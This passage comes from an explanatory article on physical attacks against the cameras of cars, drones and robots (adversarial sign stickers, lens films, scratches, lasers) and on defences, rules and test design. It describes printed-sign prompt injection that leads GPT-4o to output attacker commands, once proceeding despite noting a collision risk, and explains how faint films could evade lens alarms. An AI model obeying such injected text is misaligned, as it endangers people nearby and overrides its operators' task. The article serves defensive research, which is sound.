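The original figures were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. The sticker method had the lowest reported transfer rate, 18.9%, but was one of the two attacks that succeeded. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, but failed on every car, even though Jia and colleagues had used it to fool an unnamed commercial model.

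The 6.67% average doesn't describe the risk to any particular car well. Two of the six stop sign designs worked on the vulnerable car, while all six failed on the other car that recognised stop signs. An attacker could rent the vulnerable model of car, find a design that works and use only that one.

Three runs per combination is also very few. A design that worked 37% of the time would succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time, and a design that failed all three runs might still work occasionally. The low speed probably helped the cars. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so the camera had roughly seven times as many chances to recognise each sign.

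Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That minimum seems too high because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, including one brand they didn't test and many models they never drove.

### Signs that the car remembers

The researchers suspected that the cars were storing signs, so they parked each car and showed it a sign for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20 to 60 seconds and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, for instance by displaying the speed limit as they passed the empty spot. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a missing object for at most 3 seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its location, however long that took.

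This memory makes signs harder to hide and false signs easier to create. Suppose the car has n separate moments at which it could recognise and store a sign, and an attack works at each moment with probability p, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work every time:

> chance of hiding the sign = pⁿ

To create a false sign, it has to work only once. The chance that it fails at every moment is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

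> chance of a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives the results for ten moments.

| Chance of success at each moment | Chance of hiding a sign | Chance of creating a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | Almost 100% |

An attack's success rate at individual moments can be a poor guide to its effect on the car. The car would still register a sign about two times in three if an attack hid it at 90% of moments, and it would register a false sign just as often if it worked at only 10% of moments.

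The number of moments, n, is about d / (v × t), where d is the distance over which the camera can recognise the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it takes to store a sign. A car at 30 mph covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds. If it needs 0.2 seconds to store a sign, it has about 11 chances. If it needs a full second, it has only about two, and the 90% attack would hide the sign 81% of the time. The memory tests showed that one second was enough, but not whether a shorter time would be.

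Wang and colleagues used a version of these formulas that lets p vary with distance, and applied it to detection rates they had measured on printed stop signs. When the attacker knew the detector, the sticker method hid the sign 56.8% of the time on average, but the calculated chance of hiding it for a whole approach was 6.6%. SIB hid the sign 87.1% of the time on average, and its calculated chance for a whole approach was 45.1%. When they transferred SIB to other public models, it had a 12.4% chance of hiding a sign and a 64.2% chance of creating a false one. They didn't try to create false signs on the commercial cars, so the advantage of false signs there is an untested prediction.

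Memory doesn't fully explain the results on the cars either. The only car without memory resisted all six stop sign designs, and the car fooled by two of them had memory. Differences between the recognition models must also matter.

### What memory would mean for a lens sticker

With Li and colleagues' lens stickers, the network misread about 73% of frames. If a car that remembers the signs it recognises had ten independent frames of a stop sign, it would misread all ten only about 4% of the time (0.73¹⁰ ≈ 0.04).

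This is an illustration, and nobody has run the test. The 2019 classifier had no memory, and consecutive video frames aren't independent. If the ten frames were always right or wrong together, the chance of misreading them all would be 73%. The figure for a real approach would probably lie between 4% and 73%, a range too wide to be much use without testing.

A sticker on the lens could also affect every sign the car passes. Even if it had only a 4% chance of hiding each sign, it would hide at least one of 50 signs about 87% of the time, assuming the signs were independent. But the attacker couldn't choose which one, as they could by putting a sticker on a sign at a particular junction.

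If a car stores the signs it detects, an attacker who uses a lens sticker to create a false sign might need only one wrong reading. But the sticker would have to produce a label the car acts on, and a driving system would not act on a label like "guitar pick".

### False speed limits on a production car

Morgulis and colleagues, who worked in the car security unit of Harman International, had much more success in 2019. They altered speed limit signs so that a production car would read a different limit. They showed about 1,500 designs on a television screen, photographed them from various angles and distances, and ran the photographs through a classifier they hadn't used to design the signs. About 100 designs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it read the ordinary sign correctly. The researchers picked the most promising of these by hand and printed them at full size.

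They then drove the car around a test track in Israel's Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h and read the sign recognition results from its internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. Some made it report the false speed limit, while others froze the sign recognition system for about a minute.

The 40% and 6.67% figures aren't really comparable. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the car ignored the sign, while the 2024 study counted that as a success. Morgulis and colleagues also tested one car and printed only designs that had already passed a difficult test. But real attackers can screen their designs too, so the 40% reasonably indicates what a well-prepared attacker could have done to that car.

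Making a car misread one sign as another may also work when the car remembers what it has read. Wang and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on whether a new reading replaces the stored one. If it does, only the last reading before the car passes a speed limit sign has to be wrong; otherwise, only the first has to be. Fooling the car at one particular moment is far easier than fooling it at every moment.

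### Printed commands

Some experimental cars and drones use a vision-language model, which takes images and written instructions and replies in text. The reply may include a command such as "stop", which other software carries out. In an attack called prompt injection, someone puts text in the model's input to try to override its instructions. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026), people previously understood prompt injection as purely digital.

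Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, put their attack text on signs in front of the camera. Their attacker can't touch the vehicle or change its video, but can query the same model beforehand and knows the instructions the vehicle gives the model. A second language model suggests short phrases, software tests each one on several images, and the results guide the next suggestion. Another search then chooses the best combination of phrase and colours. In a drone landing test, the suggested phrases in plain colours succeeded in 25.5% of trials, and the best combination succeeded in 72.75%.

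The table gives the main results for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The percentages show how often the model or drone did what the attacker wanted.

| Task | Images and sign | Result scored | No attack | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Real street photographs, sign added digitally | Command | 6.2% | 81.8% |
| Choosing a roof to land on | Simulated images, sign added digitally | Chosen roof | 0% | 72.8% |
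| Finding a police car by drone | Simulated images, sign added digitally | Identified car | 0% | 92.0% |
| Landing a drone | Complete simulated flight | Where it landed | 0% | 92% |
| Driving a small robot car | Real camera, printed sign on the car ahead | Command | 4.3% | 87.8% |

The robot car tests were physical in that a real camera photographed a printed sign under different lighting and from different positions. Burbano and colleagues describe success as the car driving forward and hitting the obstacle, but the success rates are based on the commands the model gave in response to photographs, so the tests demonstrated wrong outputs, not collisions. The simulated flights went further because the drone landed on a debris-covered roof, whereas without the sign it always chose the clear one.

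Burbano and colleagues also tested InternVL2.5, which was harder to control. On driving photographs that the attacker hadn't used to design the sign, it output the attacker's command 51% of the time with the sign and 33% without it. The figures for GPT-4o were 82% and 2%. They attribute GPT-4o's higher success rates on new images to its better reading of text. If that is right, improving a model's reading could make this attack more effective, though two models from 2024 are weak evidence for a trend.

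A norm bound describes this attack poorly. The sign replaces the pixels behind it, as an adversarial patch does, and so exceeds any small limit on pixel changes. But a patch works by making the model misread the image, whereas this attack works because the model reads the sign correctly and follows its instructions. In one robot car test, GPT-4o's output noted that the car could collide with something if it moved forward, then directed the car to proceed because the sign suggested that was safe. Training the model to ignore small pixel changes wouldn't teach it to ignore instructions that a stranger puts on a sign.

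The attacker can vary the wording as well as the pixel values. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, as did "Turn izquierda", which mixes English and Spanish. An attacker with stream access could add the words to every frame, but one with contact access would struggle to use this attack because words printed on a lens film would blur as badly as dots.

### Attacks on the camera of a complete machine

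None of these sign attacks tampers with the camera. Most attacks on the camera itself have come less close to a test on the whole machine. Zhou and colleagues tested their extra lens only on distance estimates, nobody drove with He and colleagues' scratched cameras, and Jha and colleagues' malware affected a car's braking only in a simulator.

The effect of a distance error depends on the planner. In He and colleagues' strongest daytime case, the scratches made a vehicle 20 metres away appear 26 metres away, an overestimate of 30%. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph approaches a stationary vehicle and starts braking at 6 m/s² when the estimated distance falls to 15 metres, its stopping distance. If the error stays at 30% and no other sensor corrects it, the real distance will be only 11.5 metres, and the car will hit the vehicle at about 14 mph. If the planner instead leaves a 5-metre margin,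 the car will start braking at an estimated 20 metres, which is really 15.4 metres with the same error, and stop about 40 centimetres short of the vehicle.

A driver may also prevent the harm. The commercial cars in the 2024 study displayed signs to a driver, who might notice a stop sign that the car had missed. This protection is weaker if the driver relies on the display, or if the car acts on signs automatically, as Wang and colleagues say some Teslas do. Even then, missing a stop sign causes a crash only if something is crossing, and cars already have to cope with fallen signs. A false command to accelerate towards pedestrians is more dangerous because the people are already in the way, but Burbano and colleagues tested this only on photographs.

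## What protects a system whose camera can be reached?

A planner that leaves a larger safety margin limits the harm from a wrong distance estimate, whatever caused the error. Most other defences work against only one or two kinds of access. For example, a camera can attach a cryptographic signature to each image, which lets a computer check that nobody altered the image after it left the sensor. But a sticker on the lens changes the image before the camera signs it, so the image still passes the check.

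### Detecting a covered or dirty lens

*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes an alarm for surveillance cameras that compares each frame with recent normal ones. It measures average brightness and fine detail (the average difference between neighbouring pixels). In the main tests, the alarm for a covered lens required detail to fall below 45% of its usual level and brightness to change by 20 to 45 levels out of 255. Frames that trigger the alarm never enter the reference, so a cover that stays on doesn't change what counts as normal.

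In one test on artificially altered video, the detector caught 92.5% of tampering, with false alarms on 2.5% of normal sequences. On real footage from a public collection, it caught 66.7% of the kinds of cover it targets and 1.6% of other kinds. It raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of ordinary footage, but this is only limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a detector that averaged eight false alarms a day would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in that time.

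The 2019 lens sticker would probably get past this detector. Under the blending formula, even a film that mixed 30% of a single colour into every pixel would leave 70% of the fine detail, above the 45% threshold. An attacker could also apply the film while the camera is off. At start-up the detector rejects only very dark or featureless images, so it would accept the altered view as normal.

The detector also can't reliably detect camera movement, and raised an alarm in only 3 of 80 sequences with a rotated or shifted view. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated test in which changing the camera's viewpoint cut one robot model's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. Someone who can touch a robot's camera might therefore do more damage by nudging it than by designing a sticker.

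A car's view changes constantly, so its software needs another way to recognise a dirty lens. *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) divides the image into tiles and trains a network to estimate how much of each tile is covered by mud, water or other dirt. According to *SoilingNet* (2019), a car can use this kind of information to start a lens-cleaning system, give less weight to its vision software's output, or choose an image restoration method that suits the type of dirt. Cleaning may remove mud but not a scratch or a glued film, and a network trained on mud may not recognise coloured dots. If the car switches off its vision functions when it detects dirt, an attacker can disable them by putting mud on the lens.

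A mark on the lens stays at the same pixels while the scene moves, so software could find it by averaging many frames. If a pixel's brightness varies between views with a standard deviation of 50 levels, its average over 100 unrelated views is uncertain by about 50/√100 = 5 levels. The 38-level change at the centre of the red dot in the earlier example would stand out, but the 14-level change further out would be harder to separate from chance. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so collecting 100 unrelated views could take minutes of driving. An attacker who knew about the check could also use fainter dots.

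### Image enhancement against scratches

Averaging could easily miss a scratch made in the SLASH attack, because a streak appears only when a bright light hits the scratch. A technician could instead shine a small lamp at the lens from several fixed angles and compare the pictures with ones taken when the lens was new. He et al. argue that a good defence probably has to inspect the optical path itself, but they leave its design to future work.

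They reached this conclusion after using simulated scratches and the md4all depth model to test defences that process the image. The table shows how much farther away the scratches made vehicles appear at night.

| Processing before depth estimation | Increase in estimated distance | Reported drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | – |
| Flare7K++ (flare removal) | 21.5% | Total time rises from 14.6 to about 170 milliseconds per frame |
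| MFDNet (flare removal) | 19.6% | Total time rises to about 50 milliseconds; real headlights disappear |
| Zero-DCE (brightening) | 22.6% | – |
| Retinexformer (brightening) | 15.9% | Estimates rise by 7.8% even without scratches |
| NAFNet (noise removal) | 22.2% | – |
| CLAHE (contrast) | 16.9% | Scratches that make vehicles look nearer become more effective |

Flare removal worked much better in daylight, removing roughly 55–70% of the effect. But the slower method would process only about six frames per second, or one every 170 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.4 metres in that time. For scratches that made vehicles look nearer, CLAHE, a contrast-enhancement method, increased the effect from 32.4% to 37.8%.

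He and colleagues also retrained md4all, adding random scratches to about half of the training images, and then let the attacker design new scratches for the retrained model. At night, the new scratches raised its distance estimates by 20.2%, compared with 23.0% for the original model. But retraining also increased the model's ordinary night-time overestimate from 13.9% to 19.8%, so the total overestimate under attack rose from about 37% to 40%. Scratches that made vehicles look nearer worked about as well as before.

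They reported redesigning the attack for only this defence, so the figures in the table may understate what an informed attacker could do. The retraining used random scratches, and full adversarial training on the most harmful ones might work better.

### Keeping out light, sound and radio waves

A metal housing and shielded cables weaken radio interference, and soft mountings can reduce the vibration that reaches a motion sensor. None of these stops light from entering the lens. An infrared filter blocks infrared light, which many image sensors detect and people can't see. But it doesn't block visible light from lasers or lamps, and a camera that relies on infrared light at night can't use the filter then.

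Changing the exposure can make flickering light less useful to an attacker. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) describes an attack of this kind, which points a pulsed laser at a camera with a rolling shutter. A row picks up the laser if any part of its exposure overlaps the pulse, so

> rows affected ≈ (pulse length + exposure time) / delay between rows

Suppose the delay between rows is 0.02 milliseconds and the laser pulse lasts 1 millisecond. With an exposure of 0.1 milliseconds, the pulse affects about 55 rows, most of which receive laser light for their whole exposure. With an exposure of 10 milliseconds, it affects about 550 rows, but each receives laser light for at most a tenth of its exposure, so the band is wider and fainter.

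The longer exposure blurs moving objects, and in daylight the camera would need a darker filter or a smaller aperture. The attacker could also use a laser ten times as bright. Starting each frame at an unpredictable time would make the bands harder to aim. In this example, a shift of 3 milliseconds moves the bands by 150 rows.

A global shutter prevents the bands. As *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) explains, it exposes the whole sensor at once, so a flickering lamp can't light some rows and miss others. A global shutter can't prevent dazzle, or the ghosts and flares that form inside the lens.

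### Comparing cameras and other sensors

Overlapping cameras can reveal a problem with one of them, but only if the software compares their views before combining them. In work by He and colleagues, a stereo camera combined a clean view with a scratched one and reported a surface that wasn't there.

Other sensors don't automatically correct the camera's errors either. *AD²* tested two published driving systems on a 1,130-metre route in the CARLA simulator. The simulated attacks blurred the images, as sound can, added stripes like those from radio interference, or digitally inserted false objects. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each collision or broken rule. A car that completed 60% of the route, hit one vehicle and ran one stop sign would score 60 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 28.8. The worst attack cut the score by 99%, although it affected only the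 cameras.

*AD²* also proposes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between three overlapping cameras and between consecutive frames. In simulation, it detected attacks better than earlier methods. But it learned from examples of the same three attacks, so its results don't show how it would handle a lens film. A film doesn't change between frames, but it might create a mismatch between cameras. *AD²* acknowledges that attackers could design around such detectors, but argues that this may be impractical against real-time systems.

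*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares different models that process the same image, including one that draws boxes around objects and one that outlines them. An attack that fools only one of them causes a disagreement. Substituted footage of an empty road wouldn't, because both models would read it correctly. Lidar data could contradict that footage but not a misread speed limit, because only cameras can read signs, lane markings and the colours of traffic lights, though a map might help with fixed signs.

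Comparing positions can also miss an attack on the lidar. In a simple model of a camera with focal length f, an object at distance Z and sideways offset X appears at horizontal position

> u = f × X / Z

A pedestrian 10 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right appears in the same horizontal position in the camera image as one 20 metres ahead and 4 metres to the right. If an attacker moves the pedestrian along this line in the lidar data, the camera and lidar still seem to agree. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) illustrates this problem and proposes comparing the relationships between objects as well as their positions. In its example, this comparison revealed the inconsistency.

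A stronger attacker can deceive the camera and lidar together. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan, 2026) simulated a false object at matching positions in the camera image and the lidar data. The attack succeeded 85.5% of the time in tests on 400 driving scenes. Khan inserted the false data directly and did not build the infrared projector or lidar transmitter that a real attacker would need. Keeping both signals aligned on a moving car would be harder than in the simulation. Comparing sensors is still useful because it forces the attacker to do this extra work. According to *SoK*, published lidar and radar attacks also tend to assume detailed knowledge of the system, whereas many camera attacks don't.

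### Authenticating the video stream

An authenticated camera link lets a computer check where each frame came from. The camera and the computer share a secret key, and the camera uses it to calculate a short code, or tag, for every frame:

> tag = F(key, frame, frame number)

The computer recalculates each frame's tag and rejects the frame if the result differs from the tag sent with it. Changing one pixel by one level produces a different tag, so an attacker without the key gains nothing by keeping the change small. With a 64-bit tag, a random guess would succeed about once in 18 billion billion attempts. Including the frame number in the calculation stops the attacker from replaying old frames with their original tags.

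A signed image works similarly, but the camera signs it with a private key and anyone with the matching public key can check it. This is more convenient when images leave the machine, since the recipient doesn't need a secret key. Either method has to process a lot of data, since uncompressed colour video at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 30 frames per second is about 187 megabytes per second.

These checks would stop Hasan and colleagues' pedestrian-removal attack if the attacker altered the video between the camera and the check. They wouldn't stop malware that alters frames after the check, or the attack that adds a perturbation in the memory of the chip running the network. The check therefore has to happen as close to the model as possible. But resizing or compressing a frame changes its pixels and invalidates the original tag, so the component that does this has to be trustworthy and create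 a new tag. An attacker can also block frames entirely, so the machine has to treat missing frames as a fault.

Remote identity checks are harder to protect because the fraudster owns the phone. The service can use the phone's secure hardware to check that the camera and app are genuine, but this fails if the fraudster has compromised that hardware. It can also flash random colours on the screen and look for their reflection on the customer's face. A recording won't match the colours, but a live face-swap program might add them. Looking for signs of forgery in the picture alone is less dependable; the three published detectors that Hasan and colleagues tried did little better than guessing. If someone holds a good enough fake in front of a genuine camera, authentication shows only that the camera recorded it.

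### What robust training adds

Once a machine has an authenticated link, training against small pixel changes has less to do. The attacker it describes best, who can edit frames on their way to the model, now has to get past the cryptography. The attacks that remain mostly come through the lens, and they are limited to changes that the machine's monitors don't notice:

> maximise L(f(x′), y) over x′ in S(x), subject to no alarm

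Robust training is most useful if it covers the changes an attacker can physically make without being detected, such as putting a film on the lens that is too faint to trigger an alarm. A developer could add the strongest of these changes to the training images. The attacker might then have to use a darker film, which the alarm is more likely to catch.

Robust training can also make a model err more often when no one is attacking it, which makes an attack easier to mistake for an ordinary error. A developer should therefore test the model and its alarms together.

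### What current rules require

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity requirements for the approval of cars, vans, lorries and buses in countries that apply it, including those in the EU. Manufacturers must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each vehicle type and show how they have reduced them. The regulation's list of threats includes false messages, unauthorised replacement sensors and manipulation of what a sensor measures, such as using a magnet to interfere with a gearbox sensor. A sticker on a camera lens arguably counts as manipulation too, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a test for such stickers or set a minimum accuracy under attack.

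The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099, published in 2024, describes how to test systems that detect injected biometric data, such as a deepfake video that bypasses a phone's camera. It doesn't cover masks or photographs held up to a working camera, which come under a separate international standard, ISO/IEC 30107. Technical specifications are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

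Robots have their own safety standards. Gao and colleagues describe ISO 10218 for industrial robots, ISO/TS 15066 for robots that work alongside people and ISO 13482 for personal-care robots. They also discuss measurable limits on things such as speed, distance and contact force. These limits can reduce the harm from an attack on the camera, as long as the safeguards don't depend on that camera.

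### How to build a test

A useful test starts by stating what the attacker can reach, for how long and with what knowledge. The tester then measures which changes are possible on the real camera, at the apertures and light levels expected in use. For a lens sticker, this means photographing printed dots before searching for a harmful arrangement. The search should include every defence and count only attacks that cause the intended error without raising an alarm. The tester should use random dots or scratches as a control.

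Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, propose five stages of testing:

- digital tests on single frames
- short-range tests with printed or worn attacks
- changes of distance and camera
- tracking over many frames
- tests with both visible and thermal cameras, including attacks that someone can switch on when needed

They find that most research covers only the early stages.

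REAP, a 2023 benchmark for patches on road signs, uses more than 14,000 signs in real street photographs and adjusts each digital patch to match the sign's angle and lighting. This makes large tests much cheaper than they would be with printed patches, and more realistic than pasting unaltered patches onto images. But the patches never pass through a camera, and no vehicle responds to them, so REAP can't replace the later stages of testing.

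A report should give separate results for frames, encounters and the machine's behaviour. Gao and colleagues recommend stating exactly what counts as a trial, a success and a retry, and point out that a robot run with 1,000 steps is still one trial. A robot with no failures in 20 independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 13.9%, using a one-sided 95% limit. A tester needs about 356 independent trials of each system to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

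### A delivery robot with an exposed camera

One example is a robot that delivers shopping along pavements at 1.5 metres per second and often waits unattended outside shops. It has a front camera and a lidar. The attacker has two minutes alone with the lens, owns the same type of camera and knows how the robot's software and alarms work. They can't open the casing, so access to the camera's stream would need a separate test.

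If the robot takes half a second to react and brakes at 1.5 m/s², it travels 0.75 metres before braking and another 0.75 metres while braking, so its camera must detect a pedestrian at least 1.5 metres away. The testers print films, measure their effect on the robot's camera and search for one that hides pedestrians without triggering the lens alarm. A soft dummy then crosses the robot's path 60 times for each lens condition. The results in this table are invented.

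| Lens | Frames in which the camera missed the dummy | Encounters in which it missed the dummy until too late | Encounters in which the robot hit the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Film with random dots | 9% | 1 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Film designed by the attacker | 45% | 12 of 60 | 3 of 60 |

The designed film hid the dummy in 45% of frames, but the robot needed just a few good frames, so the film hid the dummy until too late in only 20% of encounters. The lidar prevented nine of the 12 possible collisions. The remaining three give a collision rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 14%. With the clean lens, there were no collisions in 60 trials, but the true rate could still be almost 5%.

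The testers could then add robust training, let the attacker design a new film and repeat the 60 encounters. If the camera missed fewer frames but the robot hit the dummy just as often, the training would have improved the model without making the robot measurably safer.

The robot also needs a safe response to a lens alarm. Gao and colleagues note that detecting an attack can prevent harm only if the machine can intervene in time. Stopping is usually safe on a pavement but can be dangerous halfway across a road, so the robot should check its lens before it leaves the shop and again before each crossing.
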